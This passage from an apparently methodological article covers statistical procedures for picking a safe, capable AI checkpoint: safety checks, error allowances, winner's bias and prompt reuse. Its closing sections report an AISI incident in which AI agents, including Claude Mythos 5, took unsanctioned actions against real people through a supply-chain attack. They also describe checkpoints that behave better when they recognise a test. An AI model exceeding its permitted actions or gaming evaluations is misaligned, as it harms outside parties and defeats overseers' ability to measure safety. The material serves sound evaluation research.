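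The total error allowance α is the sum of α₁ for the safety check and α₂ for the capability comparison. If each phase gets 2.5 percent, each of the five safety checks is allowed an error rate of about 0.5 percent. The table shows the average number of safety evaluations, using the true variances and n0 = 50.

| Checkpoint | Attack success rate | Correct result | Safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
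| A | 8% | Pass | 1,060 |
| B | 10% | Pass | 3,030 |
| C | 12% | Fail | 3,560 |
| D | 18% | Fail | 1,000 |
| E | 25% | Fail | 650 |
| Total | | | about 9,300 |

The check takes more than twice as many evaluations as finding the safest checkpoint, and B and C account for about 70 percent of them. A developer who can accept a wider tolerance would need far fewer evaluations for the check.

In simulations with five systems and a 95 percent target for correct selection, Andradóttir and colleagues made the right selection 96.9 percent of the time in the hardest configuration. Correlation between the two measures made almost no difference, which is reassuring because safety and capability scores may well be related. But they hadn't proved the guarantee for this version, which adjusts the second phase to the number of candidates that pass. The proven version always allows for all five, even if only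 two remain, so it needs more evaluations.

Pass-or-fail scores bring back the problem of a first stage with no failures. Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Feasible Systems in the Presence of a Probability Constraint*, tested a procedure designed for normally distributed scores on a system with a failure rate of 1 percent and a limit of 0.67 percent. The target was to reject the system in 95 percent of runs, but the procedure did so in fewer than 10 percent. Its first stage had only ten observations, which usually included no failures, so the procedure usually passed the system immediately. Averaging the scores in batches of 300 restored the accuracy but required about 3,500 observations.

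Their own procedure, BerF, required about 2,200 and was right 96 percent of the time. BerF compares the real system with an imaginary one that fails at exactly the permitted rate, with a random-number generator supplying the imaginary failures. It stops when one of them has H more failures than the other, where H is the smallest whole number that makes

1/(1 + θᴴ)

no larger than the permitted error. Here θ is the smallest odds ratio worth detecting. With θ = 1.5 and a 5 percent error, H is 8. BerF needs no variance estimate and therefore no first stage.

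Release decisions usually involve several limits, such as one for deception and another for unauthorized actions. *Procedures for Feasibility Detection in the Presence of Multiple Constraints* (Batur and Kim, 2005) extends the safety check to this case with the Bonferroni inequality. Three limits and five checkpoints make 15 checks, so splitting α₁ = 0.025 evenly allows each check an error probability of about 0.0017.

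If no checkpoint passes, the developer may be willing to relax a limit. Zhou, Andradóttir and Kim's *Selection of the Best in the Presence of Subjective Stochastic Constraints* lets the user list several acceptable thresholds for this case. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2026) does the same for pass-or-fail scores, but its proof applies only when the user names all the thresholds at the start. It also offers methods for adding thresholds after seeing the results, but without a guarantee. Naming safety thresholds early also makes the developer decide how much risk is acceptable before a launch date depends on the answer.

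The two phases can also run together. *Efficient comparison of constrained systems using dormancy* (Healey, Andradóttir and Kim, 2013) describes a procedure that suspends testing of a candidate when a rival is found to be more capable but its safety is still undetermined. The candidate is eliminated if the rival passes the safety check, and its testing resumes if the rival fails. This avoids further tests on a checkpoint unless the more capable one turns out to be unsafe.

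### The winner's score is too good

The winner's observed attack success rate tends to understate its true rate, because selection favours checkpoints that were lucky in testing as well as safe. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true attack success rate of 10 percent, and the evaluators test each on 100 prompts. The winner's observed rate will average about 6.6 percent. Longer tests reduce this bias but don't remove it, and a sequential procedure adds more because it tends to stop just after the winner has had a run of good results.

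The developer should therefore measure the winner again on prompts not used in the selection. About 2,800 fresh prompts would estimate an attack success rate of 8 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. These prompts should come from new attack families, since the winner may have done well on the old templates by chance.

If the winner fails to meet the safety limit on the fresh prompts, the developer may want to test the runner-up, then the next one. Each test is another chance for an unsafe checkpoint to pass by luck. A developer who plans to do this should divide the allowed error probability among the tests, or use comparison with a standard from the start.

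### Selecting again and again during training

A developer may want to choose a checkpoint at many points in a training run and continue from the winner each time. If each of ten selections has a 5 percent chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the developer can set the error probability for each selection to 0.5 percent. With five candidates and n0 = 50, this raises h² from 7.96 to 13.6, so each selection needs about 70 percent more evaluations.

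The developer often doesn't know in advance how many selections it will run. It can then give selection number r an error allowance of α/2ʳ, so that the total never exceeds α. Hong and colleagues describe a knockout tournament that splits its error this way across rounds and uses the Kim-Nelson procedure for each match. But the allowance halves with each selection. By the tenth it is about 0.005 percent, and the contests take more than three times as long as they would with the full 5 percent.

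Dividing α doesn't help if the evaluators reuse the same prompts for each selection. Suppose the training run produces fifty checkpoints that all fail on 10 percent of possible attacks, and the evaluators test them on the same 500 prompts. The checkpoint with the best score will fail on only about 7 percent of those prompts. If the developer trains further from that checkpoint, or changes the training data after reading its failures, later models may improve on those 500 prompts without becoming safer. Each selection needs new prompts, and the final measurement should use a set the training team has never seen.

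### When a checkpoint recognises the test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In October, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that reaches its targets through software they rely on.

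In that case the bad behaviour showed up during the test, but a checkpoint that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Its failure rate alone can't show whether it is safe or has only recognised the test. Suppose A's true attack success rate is 8 percent and B's is 10 percent, but B recognises some of the prompts as a test and never fails on those. B will look safer than A once it recognises more than a fifth of the prompts. More prompts of the same kind won't fix this, just as they won't fix a biased judge.

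The evaluators should record how often each checkpoint mentions being tested, though a checkpoint may recognise a test without mentioning it. If B mentions being tested in 3 percent of rounds and might have failed all of them had it not suspected a test, its true failure rate could be three points higher than observed, which is more than δ. Dropping those rounds doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining prompts are no longer a random sample and may differ between checkpoints.

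It would be better to make the test harder to recognise, for instance by building prompts from real user requests. The evaluators can also run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the failure rates. If removing the signs changes one checkpoint's failure rate by more than δ and leaves another's unchanged, the developer shouldn't rely on the selection until the evaluators have repeated it with more realistic prompts.
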